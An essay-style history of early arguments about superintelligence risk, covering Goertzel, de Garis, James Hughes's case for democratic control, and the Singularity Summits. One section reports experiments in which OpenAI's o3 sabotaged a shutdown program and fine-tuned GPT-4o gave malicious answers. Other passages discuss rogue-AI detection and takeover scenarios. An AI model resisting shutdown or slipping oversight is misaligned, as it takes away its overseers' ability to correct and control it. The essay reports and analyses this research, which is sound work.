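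### A childhood or a war

Ben Goertzel, who ran the AI company Novamente and was for a time SIAI's director of research, expected experience to shape much of a machine's character. Bailey reported that Goertzel planned to put AI "babies" and pets into virtual worlds such as Second Life, where players would enjoy teaching them. The AIs would have simulated bodies and senses, learn to get along with people, and eventually improve themselves. If one went wrong, its teachers could correct it while it was still young and weak.

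The plan's advantage is that people would learn from experiments with weak machines before building strong ones. In a 2010 blog post, Goertzel criticized what he called SIAI's "Scary Idea", the claim that anyone who built an advanced AI without a proof of safety would very probably end the human race. He accepted that this might happen but said nobody had given a rigorous argument that it was likely. He also said researchers would understand the ethics of such machines better after building early ones.

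But children respond to an upbringing partly because evolution has given them a capacity for affection and shame, which an AI might lack. Bailey also asked what would happen if an AI baby became superintelligent with the emotional stability of a teenage boy. The choice of teachers matters too. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from Twitter users, and within a day they had taught it to post racist abuse.

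Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher, doubted that anyone could choose the machine's goals. He tried to build artificial brains by letting circuits evolve, and thought the results would be too complex for people to predict. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he predicted that humanity would split over whether to build godlike machines, which he called "artilects". "Cosmists" would want to build them, even at the risk of extinction, and "Terrans" would want to stop them. He expected the Terrans to attack before the machines became too strong, and billions of people to die in the war. De Garis counted himself a Cosmist, although the prospect frightened him.

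De Garis's estimate of the deaths is poor because he extended the rising death tolls of major wars since Napoleon, and no war since 1945 has come close to the Second World War. His account of why the Terrans might strike first is better. Anyone who believes that a machine will kill everybody, and will soon be too strong to stop, has a reason to act early. Bostrom had already proposed pre-emptive force against nanotechnology, and in 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke an international ban on training powerful AI. So far, though, people have fought over AI mainly through lobbying, lawsuits and protests, and most companies that build it say they intend to keep humans in control.

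### What trained models have done

Experiments on trained models now provide evidence on two of these disagreements. The more direct test concerns Omohundro's claim that a machine will resist shutdown even if nobody has given it the goal of surviving. In 2025 the non-profit Palisade Research gave OpenAI's model o3 some simple maths problems and warned it that the computer would shut down before it finished them. The model sabotaged the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs, compared with 7 of 100 when it was told to allow the shutdown.

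Researchers at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind then told the model that the shutdown took priority over the problems, and the sabotage stopped. Palisade later found that other models sometimes sabotaged the shutdown even when the instructions clearly forbade it. Omohundro was right that self-preservation can appear as a side effect of pursuing a task. But o3 seems to have treated the shutdown as an obstacle to finishing its work, and a clear instruction, which Omohundro's chess machine would have ignored, was enough to change o3's behaviour.

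The other disagreement, between Hibbard and Yudkowsky, is over what a machine learns from examples. Also in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user about them. When asked a set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave malicious answers about a fifth of the time, and it sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans. The training had no such effect when the users in the examples asked for flawed code for a security class.

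Yudkowsky's warning looks right here, since the researchers trained the model on one narrow fault and unexpectedly got a much wider one. But the security-class result shows that the model responded to the apparent purpose of the code as well as its surface features, which gives some support to Hibbard's hope that machines can learn more about human values than the shape of a smile. The ease of the change also shows how far GPT-4o is from the machine Bostrom recommended in 2003, which would have one explicit top goal and never give it up.

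## Why did James Hughes want democratic control of AI?

James Hughes, a sociologist at Trinity College in Connecticut, wanted voters and governments to control superintelligence, whereas most safety proposals of the early 2000s left control to the people who would build it. He coined the term "democratic transhumanism" for the movement's left wing in 2002, according to the abstract of *Democratic transhumanism* (Hughes, 2005).

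Hughes's book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) defended people's freedom to alter their own bodies and minds, and argued that a majority of voters could come to support that freedom. Even the libertarian magazine Reason, in *Trans-Human Expressway*, praised the book's account of the technologies and noted that Hughes also wrote about how to persuade other citizens to welcome them.

Winning public support was central to Hughes's early case for regulation. In the conclusion of his 2002 essay *The Politics of Transhumanism*, he wrote that only "publicly accountable state regulation" would reassure a nervous public. He pointed out that trade unions are less likely to fight automation when their members can count on retraining and a safety net. He thought regulation would slow innovation at first but speed it up later by reducing resistance. This is a sensible way to win support for a new drug, but it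 is incomplete for AI because an agency could reassure the public without making the machines safer.

### The exchange of January 2002

Hughes announced the first version of the essay to the Extropians' mailing list on 6 January 2002, in a post titled *The Politics of Transhumanism* (Hughes, 2002). He claimed that the Extropians "generally waved off" catastrophic risks as easy to fix or worth taking, and he blamed this on their faith in the Singularity. He called that faith a form of millennialism, the expectation of a sudden and total transformation of the world. Yudkowsky sent a point-by-point reply less than two hours later.

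| What Hughes claimed | What Yudkowsky replied | Who was right |
|---|---|---|
| Extropians wave catastrophic risks away | The list's debates about grey goo prove otherwise, and he had been the most worried person in them | Mostly Yudkowsky |
| Vinge's Singularity referred specifically to AI | Vinge meant greater-than-human intelligence in any form | Yudkowsky, since Vinge described four routes to it |
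| The idea grew out of an ancient religious impulse | The one paper Hughes cited has no evidence for this, and believers give technical arguments | Yudkowsky about the evidence |
| Libertarians like the Singularity because it requires no collective action | "What are we doing here at the Singularity Institute, knitting sweaters?" | Both, in different senses of "collective action" |
| It will raise up a technical elite and probably wipe out everyone else | SIAI's writings say that it should benefit everybody | Yudkowsky about SIAI, Hughes about Moravec |
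| Extropians think their best insurance is to keep themselves at the cutting edge | Very few people say so, and the others shun them | Unclear, because neither had counted |

The list's archive supports Yudkowsky on the first point. But in 2000 he wanted the Singularity as soon as possible while admitting that it might kill everyone. That comes close to calling the risk acceptable, which gives Hughes a little support.

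Hughes and Yudkowsky meant different things by collective action. SIAI was a group of people working together, but Hughes meant politics, and SIAI had no politics. Yudkowsky wrote the next day that human politics were only "a temporary means to a transhuman end".

Hughes criticized the elite by quoting Moravec, who sat on the Extropians' board. Moravec had said that what people do doesn't matter, because they will be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket".

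Hughes answered Yudkowsky on 7 January. He said he wished he had paid more attention to SIAI's work before writing, and that he had meant "millennial" as a sociological observation rather than an insult. He admitted that he had millennial longings himself. Yudkowsky replied, correctly, that the essay used millennialism to explain beliefs that Hughes considered false and harmful. He had earlier pointed out that people told stories about flying long before the Wright brothers, and that those stories were no reason to expect an aeroplane to crash.

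By March, Hughes had revised the essay as *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* (Hughes, 2002). He now granted that belief in the Singularity was "uniquely grounded in rational, scientific argument" among millenarian movements, but he kept the sentence about waving risks away. He also cited a new poll of Extropians. On average, they expected the next breakthrough that would "radically reshape the future of humanity" in 2017, and only 21% expected no such event. The question was broad enough to include a cure for ageing, and the answers don't show whether anyone was ignoring the dangers. The poll did support Hughes's account of their politics, since 56% called themselves libertarians or anarchists.

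Max More found the essay "disturbing in its tone, slant, and apparent intent". The essay's conclusions led Hughes to join the World Transhumanist Association (WTA), where he became secretary. Some Extropians suspected him of trying to turn the association into a vehicle for the left. Its members were already less libertarian than the Extropians. *Politics of the WTA* (Hughes, 2006) reports that 11% of them chose the label "libertarian" in 2003 and 10% in 2005, though a few others chose related labels such as "anarcho-capitalist".

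### The programme of 2007

Hughes spoke about AI itself on 8 September 2007 at the Singularity Summit, a San Francisco conference organised by SIAI. According to the transcript, *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?* (Hughes, 2007), he said he had believed in human-level AI since he was about twelve, for "not entirely rational reasons". He thought such AI was very likely within fifty years and probably very dangerous, because it might magnify its owners' malice or develop harmful aims of its own.

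Hughes disagreed with SIAI about how well people could understand an AI's mind. His family had kept a gecko for ten years, and he had never felt that he was communicating with it, although he believed he shared 60% of his DNA with it. An AI would share no evolutionary history with us. He joked that if it tried to contact the most intelligent thing on Earth, it might choose the New York Stock Exchange or the bacteria in our gut.

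Hughes called Friendly AI a good project but doubted that friendliness would last, because a machine's motives could drift or somebody could edit them. He showed a cartoon in which a robot swears "on Wikipedia's entry for 'Honor'" not to kill anyone and then slips away to edit the entry.

Bostrom's argument that a machine would protect its goals doesn't resolve this, because the robot in the cartoon keeps its goals while changing the definition its promise depends on. Hughes was also right that other people can edit a machine's motives, as researchers did in 2025 when they trained GPT-4o on insecure code.

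Hughes first proposed that governments and security companies develop ways to detect and defend against self-willed programs, whether these evolved by accident or somebody released them. He modelled this on the worldwide response to computer viruses and gave the example of the Storm worm, which was in the news that week. Storm had taken over as many as two million computers and linked them into a remotely controlled network. When researchers tried to examine the network, it flooded their connections with traffic. Hughes had looked for people in computer security who were thinking about future threats from AI, and found hardly any.

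Criminals had programmed Storm to defend their spam business, so it had no will of its own, but it shows how the proposed defence would work. Security companies capture a copy of a virus, find a pattern that identifies it, and send the pattern to their customers. In September 2007 Microsoft used an update to remove Storm from more than a quarter of a million computers in about a week. The method depends on having earlier copies to study, and on the program changing more slowly than the defenders update their patterns. The first dangerous AI would have no earlier copies, and it might be able to rewrite itself.

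The following month, in the blog discussion *The Superlative Summary* (2007), a commenter known as "Utilitarian" objected that AI was far less likely to evolve from computer viruses than to be built on purpose. That has been true so far, but the detectors would be just as useful against an AI that escaped from its builders.

Hughes also saw that only an AI might be powerful enough to catch a rogue AI, and people would then have to control the police AI. He compared this to a soldier riding an elephant into battle. He suggested that people enhance their own intelligence to keep up, as Vinge had proposed, and keep human brains in the control system. He expected Singularitarians to object that an AI would turn itself into a god "in 3.5 seconds". "Well, okay, maybe," he said, adding that people should then discuss how to prevent it. He didn't suggest a way to do so, and a takeoff anywhere near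 that fast would defeat all his other proposals.

### What became of the proposals

The law has come closest to Hughes's ideas on detection. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, developers of the most powerful models must report certain incidents to the state's emergency office, usually within 15 days. These include a loss of control that injures somebody, and a model that deceives its developer to evade safety controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The state relies on the companies to notice these incidents, whereas Hughes wanted independent watchers on the network.

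Companies can be good at noticing misuse because their models run on computers they control. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had caught hackers, who it believed worked for the Chinese government, using its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations. Anthropic could close their accounts, but nobody could cut off their access that way if they were running a copy of a model on their own machines.

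Hughes pointed to the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996 as a model for international agreements. Under it, about forty countries coordinate their controls on exports of weapons and of technology with military uses, including supercomputers and some software. It was a weak model because each member decides for itself which exports to allow, China doesn't belong, and export controls don't limit what a country builds at home. In January 2025 the American government issued a rule that would have restricted exports of the most advanced AI models themselves. The next administration withdrew it in May, before companies had to comply.

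Hughes compared his proposed licences for dangerous capabilities to driving licences. He also suggested that perhaps only governments should own a superintelligence above a certain level, as with nuclear weapons, and that some technology might need a ban. He doubted that it was always "better to be dead than to delay the Singularity". This was bold in front of that audience, but he did not specify which systems would need a licence or what test they would have to pass, and licensing could not work without those rules.

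Regulators have since found a rough answer to the first question by counting the calculations used in training. Since August 2025, a company that offers a model in the European Union trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations has had to notify the European Commission and to assess and reduce the most serious risks, but it doesn't need permission to offer the model. China requires a chatbot to pass a review before a company can offer it to the public, and its internet regulator had registered 346 such services by the end of March 2025. This is effectively a licence, but the review is mainly about what the chatbot says, especially on politics.

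The social wage has made less progress. Hughes expected machines to take over most jobs by the middle of the century, and wanted rich countries to pay everybody an income out of what the robots produced. He cited one forecast of 50% unemployment by 2050 and another of 60% by 2030, though he thought the second was probably much too optimistic. (American unemployment was between 4% and 5% in 2025.) He didn't say what to tax or how much to pay. Suppose that each of the roughly 270 million American adults received $12,000 a year:

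270,000,000 × $12,000 = $3.24 trillion

The federal government collected about $5.2 trillion in 2025, so the payments would take more than three-fifths of its revenue. An economy full of productive robots could afford this much more easily, but only if the government could tax the robots' owners. No country pays a dividend from automation, but Alaska shows on a small scale that such a scheme can work. It invests part of its oil revenue and pays every resident an equal dividend, which was $1,000 in 2025.

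Hughes also had trouble showing that transhumanists wanted a basic income. *James Hughes Flogs for Robot Cult* (2009) complained that he was presenting the idea as part of transhumanism when only "a vanishingly small minority" of transhumanists supported it.

Finally, Hughes thought that machines able to understand and obey the duties of a democratic citizen should be allowed to own property and vote. He was uneasy about building minds that must always put human interests first, which he compared to forcing racists through re-education. Giving machines citizens' rights conflicts with the rest of his programme, because they could then object to the monitoring. He also didn't explain how to count the votes of a mind that can copy itself, since one voter could become about a billion after thirty doublings.

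So far, lawmakers in some US states have moved against legal rights for AI. In 2024 Utah barred its government from granting AI legal personhood, and a bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare all AI systems nonsentient. A few companies take the possibility of AI sentience more seriously. In August 2025 Anthropic let some of its Claude models end persistently abusive conversations, partly in case the models have interests of their own.

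### Four ways to misjudge a catastrophe

Hughes said at the Summit that millennial hopes and fears could distort people's judgement of risk. He developed the point in *Avoiding Millennialist Cognitive Biases* (Hughes, 2008), a talk at the Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks, and in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom and Cirkovic edited.

He borrowed his types from Christian theology, where believers disagree about what people can do to bring about the perfect world. Premillennialists think that everything will get worse until God intervenes, and that people can't affect the timing. In a secular version, a lucky few upload themselves while the rest of humanity is "left behind". Amillennialists believe that the new age has already begun within some institution or movement, as an enthusiast might see the internet as an emerging global mind. Postmillennialists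 believe that people must build the better world first. Hughes had put Yudkowsky in this group in 2002.

From this history he drew four biases. His writings and talks supply an AI example of each:

| Bias | What the person concludes | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Utopian | Things will turn out well, so the dangers deserve little attention | Kurzweil, who admits that machines could destroy humanity but remains enthusiastic |
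| Apocalyptic | Disaster is coming, so the benefits hardly matter | Joy, who wants to give up whole lines of research |
| Fatalist | Nothing that people do will change the outcome | Moravec, who expects robots to replace us whatever we do |
| Messianic | One person or project will save the world | "Three guys in their shorts" in a laboratory who expect to solve all the world's problems |

Hughes didn't want people to give up these feelings, because fear can be useful. In the late 1990s many people expected computers to fail on 1 January 2000, since old programs stored the year as two digits. Some bought guns and generators. But governments and companies also spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs and new equipment, and many analysts believe this prevented serious failures. Hughes thought fear of bioterrorism had done more harm, by diverting American money from more common diseases.

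*Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports a psychological study in which people's beliefs about the end of the world predicted whether they wanted to prevent global dangers, including AI, or ignore them.

The typology is too broad because it has a label for everybody. An optimist is utopian, a pessimist is apocalyptic, someone who thinks action is useless is a fatalist, and someone who acts may be messianic. Hughes admitted that any of these attitudes can be correct, and that fear of nuclear war was entirely reasonable during the Cuban missile crisis. The labels are therefore useful for examining your own opinions, but not for determining whether someone else's forecast is wrong.

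Hughes also believed that all four biases make people underrate political action. He listed no bias that makes people overrate it, although as a sociologist who wanted governments to license superintelligence, he arguably had reason to look for one.

### Could a wise machine replace democracy?

Hughes gave his fullest defence of democracy in *Problems of Transhumanism* (Hughes, 2010). He thought transhumanists had inherited two Enlightenment traditions, one that trusted free people to work out their own interests and another that hoped an enlightened monarch would do it for them. In surveys of the World Transhumanist Association in 2005 and 2007, a third of respondents did not agree that multi-party democracy with civil liberties was the best existing political system.

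His main target was Coherent Extrapolated Volition, Yudkowsky's plan for an AI that would act on humanity's idealised wishes. Hughes compared this to Leninism, in which the party claims to know the workers' true interests better than the workers do. Yudkowsky had written that it would be silly to argue with "your own extrapolated volition", but that is true only if the machine has worked out your wishes correctly, and your disagreement may be the best sign that it hasn't. The comparison is still somewhat unfair, because Yudkowsky wanted the AI to start from everybody's own wishes.

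Hughes was less critical of Bostrom's singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. By Bostrom's later definition, a singleton must be able to stop any threat to its own supremacy and to control things like taxes and territory. Hughes accepted that it might prevent wars and arms races, and noted that Bostrom allowed for a democratic world government. He called Bostrom "far more open-minded about the possible nature of the global dictator" than Yudkowsky. Hughes's joking term "dictator" fits even an elected singleton, since it could use its power over rivals to abolish elections.

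Another transhumanist, Michael Anissimov, had argued that power corrupts people because evolution made them selfish, so an AI built without selfish motives would be safe to trust. Even if that is true, an unselfish ruler can be mistaken. Hughes instead wanted to use AI to help citizens understand and pursue their own interests. He offered little evidence that democracies would handle the danger well, and he admitted that their record on climate change and weapons made it hard to keep his faith in them.

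Charles Rubin, a political scientist, replied in The New Atlantis that enlightened despots were the wrong comparison, because their liberal reforms tended to undermine their own rule, whereas rule by a superintelligence would be permanent by design. This makes the case against such rule stronger than Hughes had made it.

Rubin also singled out a sentence near the end of the essay, where Hughes wrote that he "also would be tempted" by a machine despot if he could convince himself that it was the only way forward. Rubin wondered whether Hughes was yearning to be convinced. A reader objected that Rubin had ignored Hughes's call to defend democracy, and an editor replied that readers expect to find an author's deepest conclusions in his last paragraph. The reader was right, because Hughes goes on to say in that paragraph that transhumanists should pursue a better world through liberal democracy.

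Rubin's better criticism was that Hughes valued democracy mainly as a good route to a posthuman future. Anyone who defends democracy by its results has to give it up if a machine gets better results. Hughes could have answered that voters can remove a bad government without first agreeing on what a good one would do, a power they would need most under a ruler whose reasoning they couldn't check.

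## What was argued at the Singularity Summits?

The argument about superintelligence reached its largest live audiences at the Singularity Summits, seven conferences held in California and New York between 2006 and 2012. Both believers and sceptics spoke, including roboticists, philosophers, investors and a professional magician.

### Who ran them

Accounts differ on who founded the Summit. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* lists the founders as the institute itself (then called SIAI), Kurzweil, and Peter Thiel, the PayPal co-founder who had become the institute's patron. But when the life-extension blog Fight Aging! called SIAI the main force behind the 2006 meeting, SIAI's executive director, Tyler Emerson, emailed a correction. According to his email, included in the blog's *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program had organised the event and SIAI was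 only a co-sponsor.

Stanford hosted the 2006 Summit and announced it jointly with SIAI in a press release, which Yudkowsky (2006) sent to the Extropians' list as *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*. Kurzweil's publicist credited Emerson with leading the effort. A university's name made a meeting about superintelligence look more respectable, which may explain the emphasis on Stanford. SIAI ran the Summits itself from 2007.

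The first Summit was free and lasted a day. Its publicist wrote, in a post quoted in Fight Aging!'s *Roundup on the Singularity Summit at Stanford*, that it filled more than 1,800 seats and had another 1,000 people on the waiting list. Bailey put the 2007 audience at about 600. Myers (2009) reported in *Machine Intelligence* that more than 800 people came in 2009 and that a weekend ticket cost $498. MIRI also gives a figure of over 800 for a typical Summit. After the 2012 meeting, MIRI sold the event to Singularity University, a training company that Kurzweil had co-founded.

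The table below shows how many talks each year were about the danger or safety of AI. The talks come from an online index, *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*, which covers 2006 to 2011, and from MIRI's programme for 2012, plus four talks missing from the index. Welcomes, panels, interviews and debates don't count. A talk qualifies if its title, its advertised question or a report of its contents shows that it was mainly about AI harming people or escaping their control, or about how to prevent this.

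| Year | Place | Talks | On AI danger or safety | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Stanford | 11 | 2 | Bostrom, Yudkowsky |
| 2007 | San Francisco | 19 | 5 | Omohundro, Hall, Harper, Hughes, Yudkowsky |
| 2008 | San Jose | 13 | 0 | |
| 2009 | New York | 27 | 4 | Salamon (twice), Goertzel, Yudkowsky |
| 2010 | San Francisco | 20 | 1 | David Hanson |
| 2011 | New York | 23 | 1 | Yudkowsky |
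| 2012 | San Francisco | 14 | 1 | Muehlhauser |
| All | | 127 | 14 | |

That is about one talk in nine, and the share fell over time, from 11 of the first 70 talks to 3 of the last 57. Adding half a dozen doubtful cases, such as Vinge's 2012 talk on "first movers", would still leave the overall share below one in six.

### Stanford, 2006

The organisers advertised Kurzweil's talk by asking whether the takeoff would be hard or soft and how people would stay in control. He predicted human-level AI in 2029 and a Singularity in 2045, and the sixteen years between them would make the takeoff soft.

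The bloggers who covered the talk were more interested in his promises about health. One quoted him as saying medicine would add a year to life expectancy every year within 15 years. Fifteen years later, in 2021, American life expectancy was lower than when he spoke, partly because of Covid-19. By 2024 he had moved the date to 2029.

Hofstadter, who had organised the Stanford symposium of 2000, spoke second. He doubted much of Kurzweil's scenario but complained that scientists wouldn't examine it. The blogger behind Science and Reason's *Is the singularity near?* was in the audience and thought Hofstadter's best point was that the subject needed much more rigorous discussion. The blogger couldn't see much "science" in Kurzweil's ideas, though he rated him one of the more rigorous speakers. The other was Sebastian Thrun, who hardly mentioned the Singularity and described a robot car that his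 laboratory had actually built. (Drexler looked bored and didn't return after lunch.)

In 2023 Hofstadter publicly changed his mind. He told the game designer Amy Jo Kim in an interview that he had always thought machines could match human intelligence in principle, but had considered this too distant to worry about. Programs such as ChatGPT had convinced him that it was not. He now feared that machines would soon leave people far behind, and he found the prospect terrifying. The change was striking because he had spent decades arguing that such programs understood nothing. But he was judging how capable the machines had become and how fast, and he offered no new argument about what they would do to us.

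Bostrom's talk had "Artificial Intelligence" in its title, but he told the audience that it would be mainly about existential risk. In the transcript, IEET's *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (2007), he lists badly programmed superintelligence with other dangers, including asteroids and hostile aliens. The organisers had promised that he would discuss whether superintelligence could reduce other dangers, such as nanotechnological war, but the transcript contains no answer.

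He spent most of the talk defining existential risk and going through examples, much as he had in his 2002 paper. He said four authors had recently written about the subject and all found the risk alarmingly high, although their numbers were "grabbed from a hat, to some extent". Their estimates also differed more than he implied. Leslie put the risk at 30% over 500 years, and the British astronomer Martin Rees put it at 50% over a century. Spread evenly over those periods, Leslie's risk is about 0.07% a year and Rees's is about 0.7%. Rees was also estimating whether our present civilisation would survive, and it could collapse much more easily than the species could die out.

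Bostrom was more convincing about where to look for danger. People have survived earthquakes, asteroids and natural plagues for at least 100,000 years, or 1,000 centuries. If such things had carried a 1% risk of extinction per century, the chance of surviving so long would have been:

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

So the natural risk is almost certainly far below 1% a century, and most of the danger must come from things people have only recently begun to do. (The argument is slightly too reassuring about nature, because a species that died out couldn't make it.)

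In the last part of the talk, Bostrom discussed why people neglect such risks. He cited an experiment that asked people how much they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. They offered $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. If people hardly notice the difference between thousands and hundreds of thousands, they may not notice the difference between a disaster and the end of the world either. On remedies, Bostrom said "we don't really know" and recommended more research, including on Friendly AI.

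Bill McKibben, an environmental writer, appeared from Maine as a life-size 3D image to give a talk called "Being good enough". According to a live blog quoted by Fight Aging!, he said that people should aim to live rather than to live forever, and that they were less happy than fifty years earlier despite everything they had gained. The blogger called this a shallow platitude and replied that one can pursue both aims.

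McKibben's case differs from Joy's because it would hold even if the technology were perfectly safe. That makes it harder to answer with safety measures, but also harder to impose on other people, because someone dying at forty may reasonably feel that she hasn't had enough of life. His preferred future is close to what Bostrom called a "crunch" and counted as an existential disaster, so the two men disagreed deeply about what there was to lose. According to one summary of the day, the speakers most hostile to change got the loudest applause.

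Three days before the meeting, Hibbard had read all the speakers' statements on the Summit's website and complained that none of them would defend government regulation of AI. He thought Hughes was the obvious choice to do so, and also suggested the Dalai Lama, as an ethical leader with an interest in technology. He seems to have been right about the programme. Bostrom, his best hope, spoke of building "policy communities" but not of regulating AI. The organisers invited Hughes the next year.

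### San Francisco, 2007

Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist and co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, gave the first talk of the second Summit, "The Singularity: A Period Not An Event". In *IEEE Spectrum* the following year, he explained that he expected machines to become more intelligent unevenly, one generation at a time, because customers would pay for better ones. He didn't expect a single sudden breakthrough to produce a general intelligence.

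Events so far have fit Brooks's prediction that the singularity would be a period rather than an event. AI companies have released a long series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last, and have often found the faults of one before releasing the next. But this hasn't yet tested Good's argument, which is about machines that do the design work without us. Brooks also didn't say how long the period would last. If it lasted three years, a parliament that takes four years to pass a law couldn't respond before it ended, so the period would be much like an event for that parliament.

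Yudkowsky spoke next and divided believers in the Singularity into three schools. Bostrom had made a similar division in 1998, but Yudkowsky's became better known. In a version that he published online that month, each school has a modest claim and a bold one:

| School | Modest claim | Bold claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology helps people make more technology, so change speeds up | Progress follows smooth curves, so we can predict when machines will reach a given level |
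| Event horizon (Vinge) | Minds better than ours will make the future stranger than past changes did | Nobody can predict anything that happens after such minds appear |
| Intelligence explosion (Good) | Intelligence that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop | The loop runs away and soon produces a superintelligence |

The schools' modest claims are compatible, and Bailey quotes Yudkowsky as telling the audience that the schools "support each other", but their bold claims conflict. Kurzweil's curves run well past 2029, when he expects machines to match people, but if the event horizon is real, nobody can draw a curve beyond that point.

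Progress would also stop following the curves after an intelligence explosion, because they reflect how fast human engineers worked. Yudkowsky asked the audience to imagine a brain that ran a million times faster and did a year's thinking every 31 seconds. If such minds designed computers, and thinking were the only thing that took time, a doubling that used to take a year would take 31 seconds. Factories and experiments would slow this down enormously, as Max More had argued, but there would be no reason to expect progress to return to Kurzweil's curve.

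The intelligence explosion and the event horizon also conflict. Anyone who says that a runaway machine will keep its goals, or use our atoms for something else, is predicting what happens beyond the horizon. SIAI's plan for Friendly AI depended on such predictions, so Yudkowsky couldn't accept Vinge's bold claim and still pursue that plan.

Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, questioned whether progress was accelerating at all. He had no quarrel with computers. In a novel of 1986, set 1,500 years in the future, Arthur C. Clarke imagined a library of a few billion pages that served one reader at a time and took tens of seconds to answer. Google had passed that in twenty years. But Norvig pointed out that world output had grown at a steady 1.6% a year for a century, and that life expectancy had also risen steadily. (The 1.6% fits output per person, since total output grew about twice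 as fast.)

Kurzweil replied by video link that his forecasts were mainly about information technology, and that output figures leave out how much better products have become. The second reply is weaker than it sounds. If the figures understate growth by one percentage point every year, true growth was 2.6% and still steady. They would be consistent with an acceleration only if the understatement grew each year, and Kurzweil would have to show that it did.

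Several speakers discussed how to make AI safe. J. Storrs Hall, a nanotechnology researcher, thought fixed rules would fail because the world changes, and asked how the Code of Hammurabi would apply to the Enron fraud. Yudkowsky made a similar point by asking what values the ancient Greeks would have given their machines. An AI faithful to those values would have vetoed the abolition of slavery. Instead of fixed rules, Hall wanted builders to give AIs a conscience that could apply old principles to new cases. He also wanted them to publish the source code.

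Hall borrowed an argument for openness from Robin Hanson, who had told him that we already live with "superhuman psychopaths", namely corporations, and aren't all dead. Outside auditors can inspect corporations' books, which helps restrain them. The comparison is weaker for today's AI, because people write accounts for other people to read, whereas a trained model consists of billions of numbers that even its makers can't read. If those numbers are published, outsiders can test the model but still can't read its goals from them.

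Charles Harper of the Templeton Foundation worried that science creates new powers faster than cultures learn to handle them. Bailey thought Harper was wrong, because historically people had become richer, freer and less violent as their technology improved. But past successes are weak evidence about a technology whose first serious failure might be impossible to recover from.

Few speakers worried that they had too little time, though some gave very early dates. Peter Voss, who ran a small AI company, said that AIs would arrive "almost certainly in less than 10 years" and quite likely in less than five. Goertzel promised a positive Singularity in nine years "if we really, really try", but both dates passed without either event happening.

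### Kurzweil against Horgan, 2008

At the third Summit, Kurzweil debated John Horgan, a science journalist who had argued in his book *The End of Science* that the greatest discoveries had already been made. Horgan had published his case against the Singularity in *IEEE Spectrum* that June. He argued that neuroscientists had no idea how the brain produces a mind. They had not deciphered the "neural code", the rules by which electrical pulses carry thoughts and memories, and the code might differ from one person to the next. Until someone deciphered it, he argued, faster computers would not help anyone copy a mind.

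Kurzweil usually answered that brain scanning and modelling were improving exponentially too. So far Horgan has been right about the brain. Scientists published the wiring of a tiny worm's 302 neurons in 1986 and still can't simulate its behaviour faithfully. In 2024 a large team published the wiring of a fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has some 600,000 times as many. At the 2009 Summit Anders Sandberg said that emulating a human brain was about twenty years away, which now looks far too soon.

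Horgan's objection matters much more for uploading than for AI, because engineers built chatbots without working out the neural code. The same is true of Paul Allen's "complexity brake" argument, which came three years later.

### Salamon's estimate, 2009

Anna Salamon, a researcher at SIAI, both opened and closed the 2009 Summit. Her first talk made four claims, which according to Wood (2009), in *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, didn't depend on the details of the technology:

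1. Intelligence can radically transform the world.
2. An intelligence explosion may be sudden.
3. An uncontrolled explosion would kill us and destroy practically everything we care about.
4. A controlled one could save us, so although control is difficult, it is worth working on.

Salamon's *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, a rough transcript, gives her reasons. For the second claim, she said that the first digital mind would be hard to build but the next would only be a copy. Engineers could also edit such a mind and test the result in minutes, whereas a child takes twenty years to grow up. For the third, she argued that, for most goals, there is some better use for our atoms than leaving them in us. An AI that wanted trading partners could probably design better ones than us. Even if it ignored us as we ignore ants, we might not be safe, because people have left ants alone less and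 less as they have found other uses for the land.

She bases her third claim on how many kinds of mind are possible and how few of them would care about us. That doesn't by itself make an uncaring mind probable, because builders choose a design and train it for a purpose rather than picking a mind at random. The probability depends on how often they fail to get the mind they intended, which we can't learn by counting possible minds.

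In the closing talk she tried to work out how much research on the problem was worth. She multiplied four probabilities, which a listener repeated in *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity*:

- People build AI before something else kills them: 80%
- AI without safeguards kills everyone: 80%
- People manage to create safeguards: 40%
- Current work makes the difference: 30%

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 ≈ 0.077

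Salamon gave the result as 7%, which is the chance that current work saves the world. A reporter for The New Atlantis (2009) wrongly guessed that it was the chance of the world ending. By her figures, AI threatens everyone in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and the safeguards fail in 60% of those, so the chance that AI kills everybody is 38%.

With seven billion people alive, a 7% chance of saving them all is worth about 490 million lives. Salamon then divided this up and said that $100 of funding would buy "something like 800 lives", as would half a day of work. A reader quoted the passage beneath a fundraising appeal by the Singularity Institute (2011). At eight lives per dollar, the whole effort would cost:

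490,000,000 ÷ 8 ≈ $61 million

She warned the audience not to trust the calculation too much but said the bargain seemed robust. Even if all four probabilities are twice as high as they should be, the true result is a sixteenth as large, and saving a life costs $2. If all four are ten times too high, it costs about $1,250, which is still less than the few thousand dollars the best health charities need.

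But the fourth number differs from the others because nobody could say what "current work" would achieve. It might have achieved nothing, or even done harm, for instance by drawing ambitious people into building the dangerous machine. The calculation also gives an average for the whole effort, while a donor needs to know what the next $100 will do. Salamon later lowered her estimate, though she still thought it high, and said she wouldn't call any particular calculation robust.

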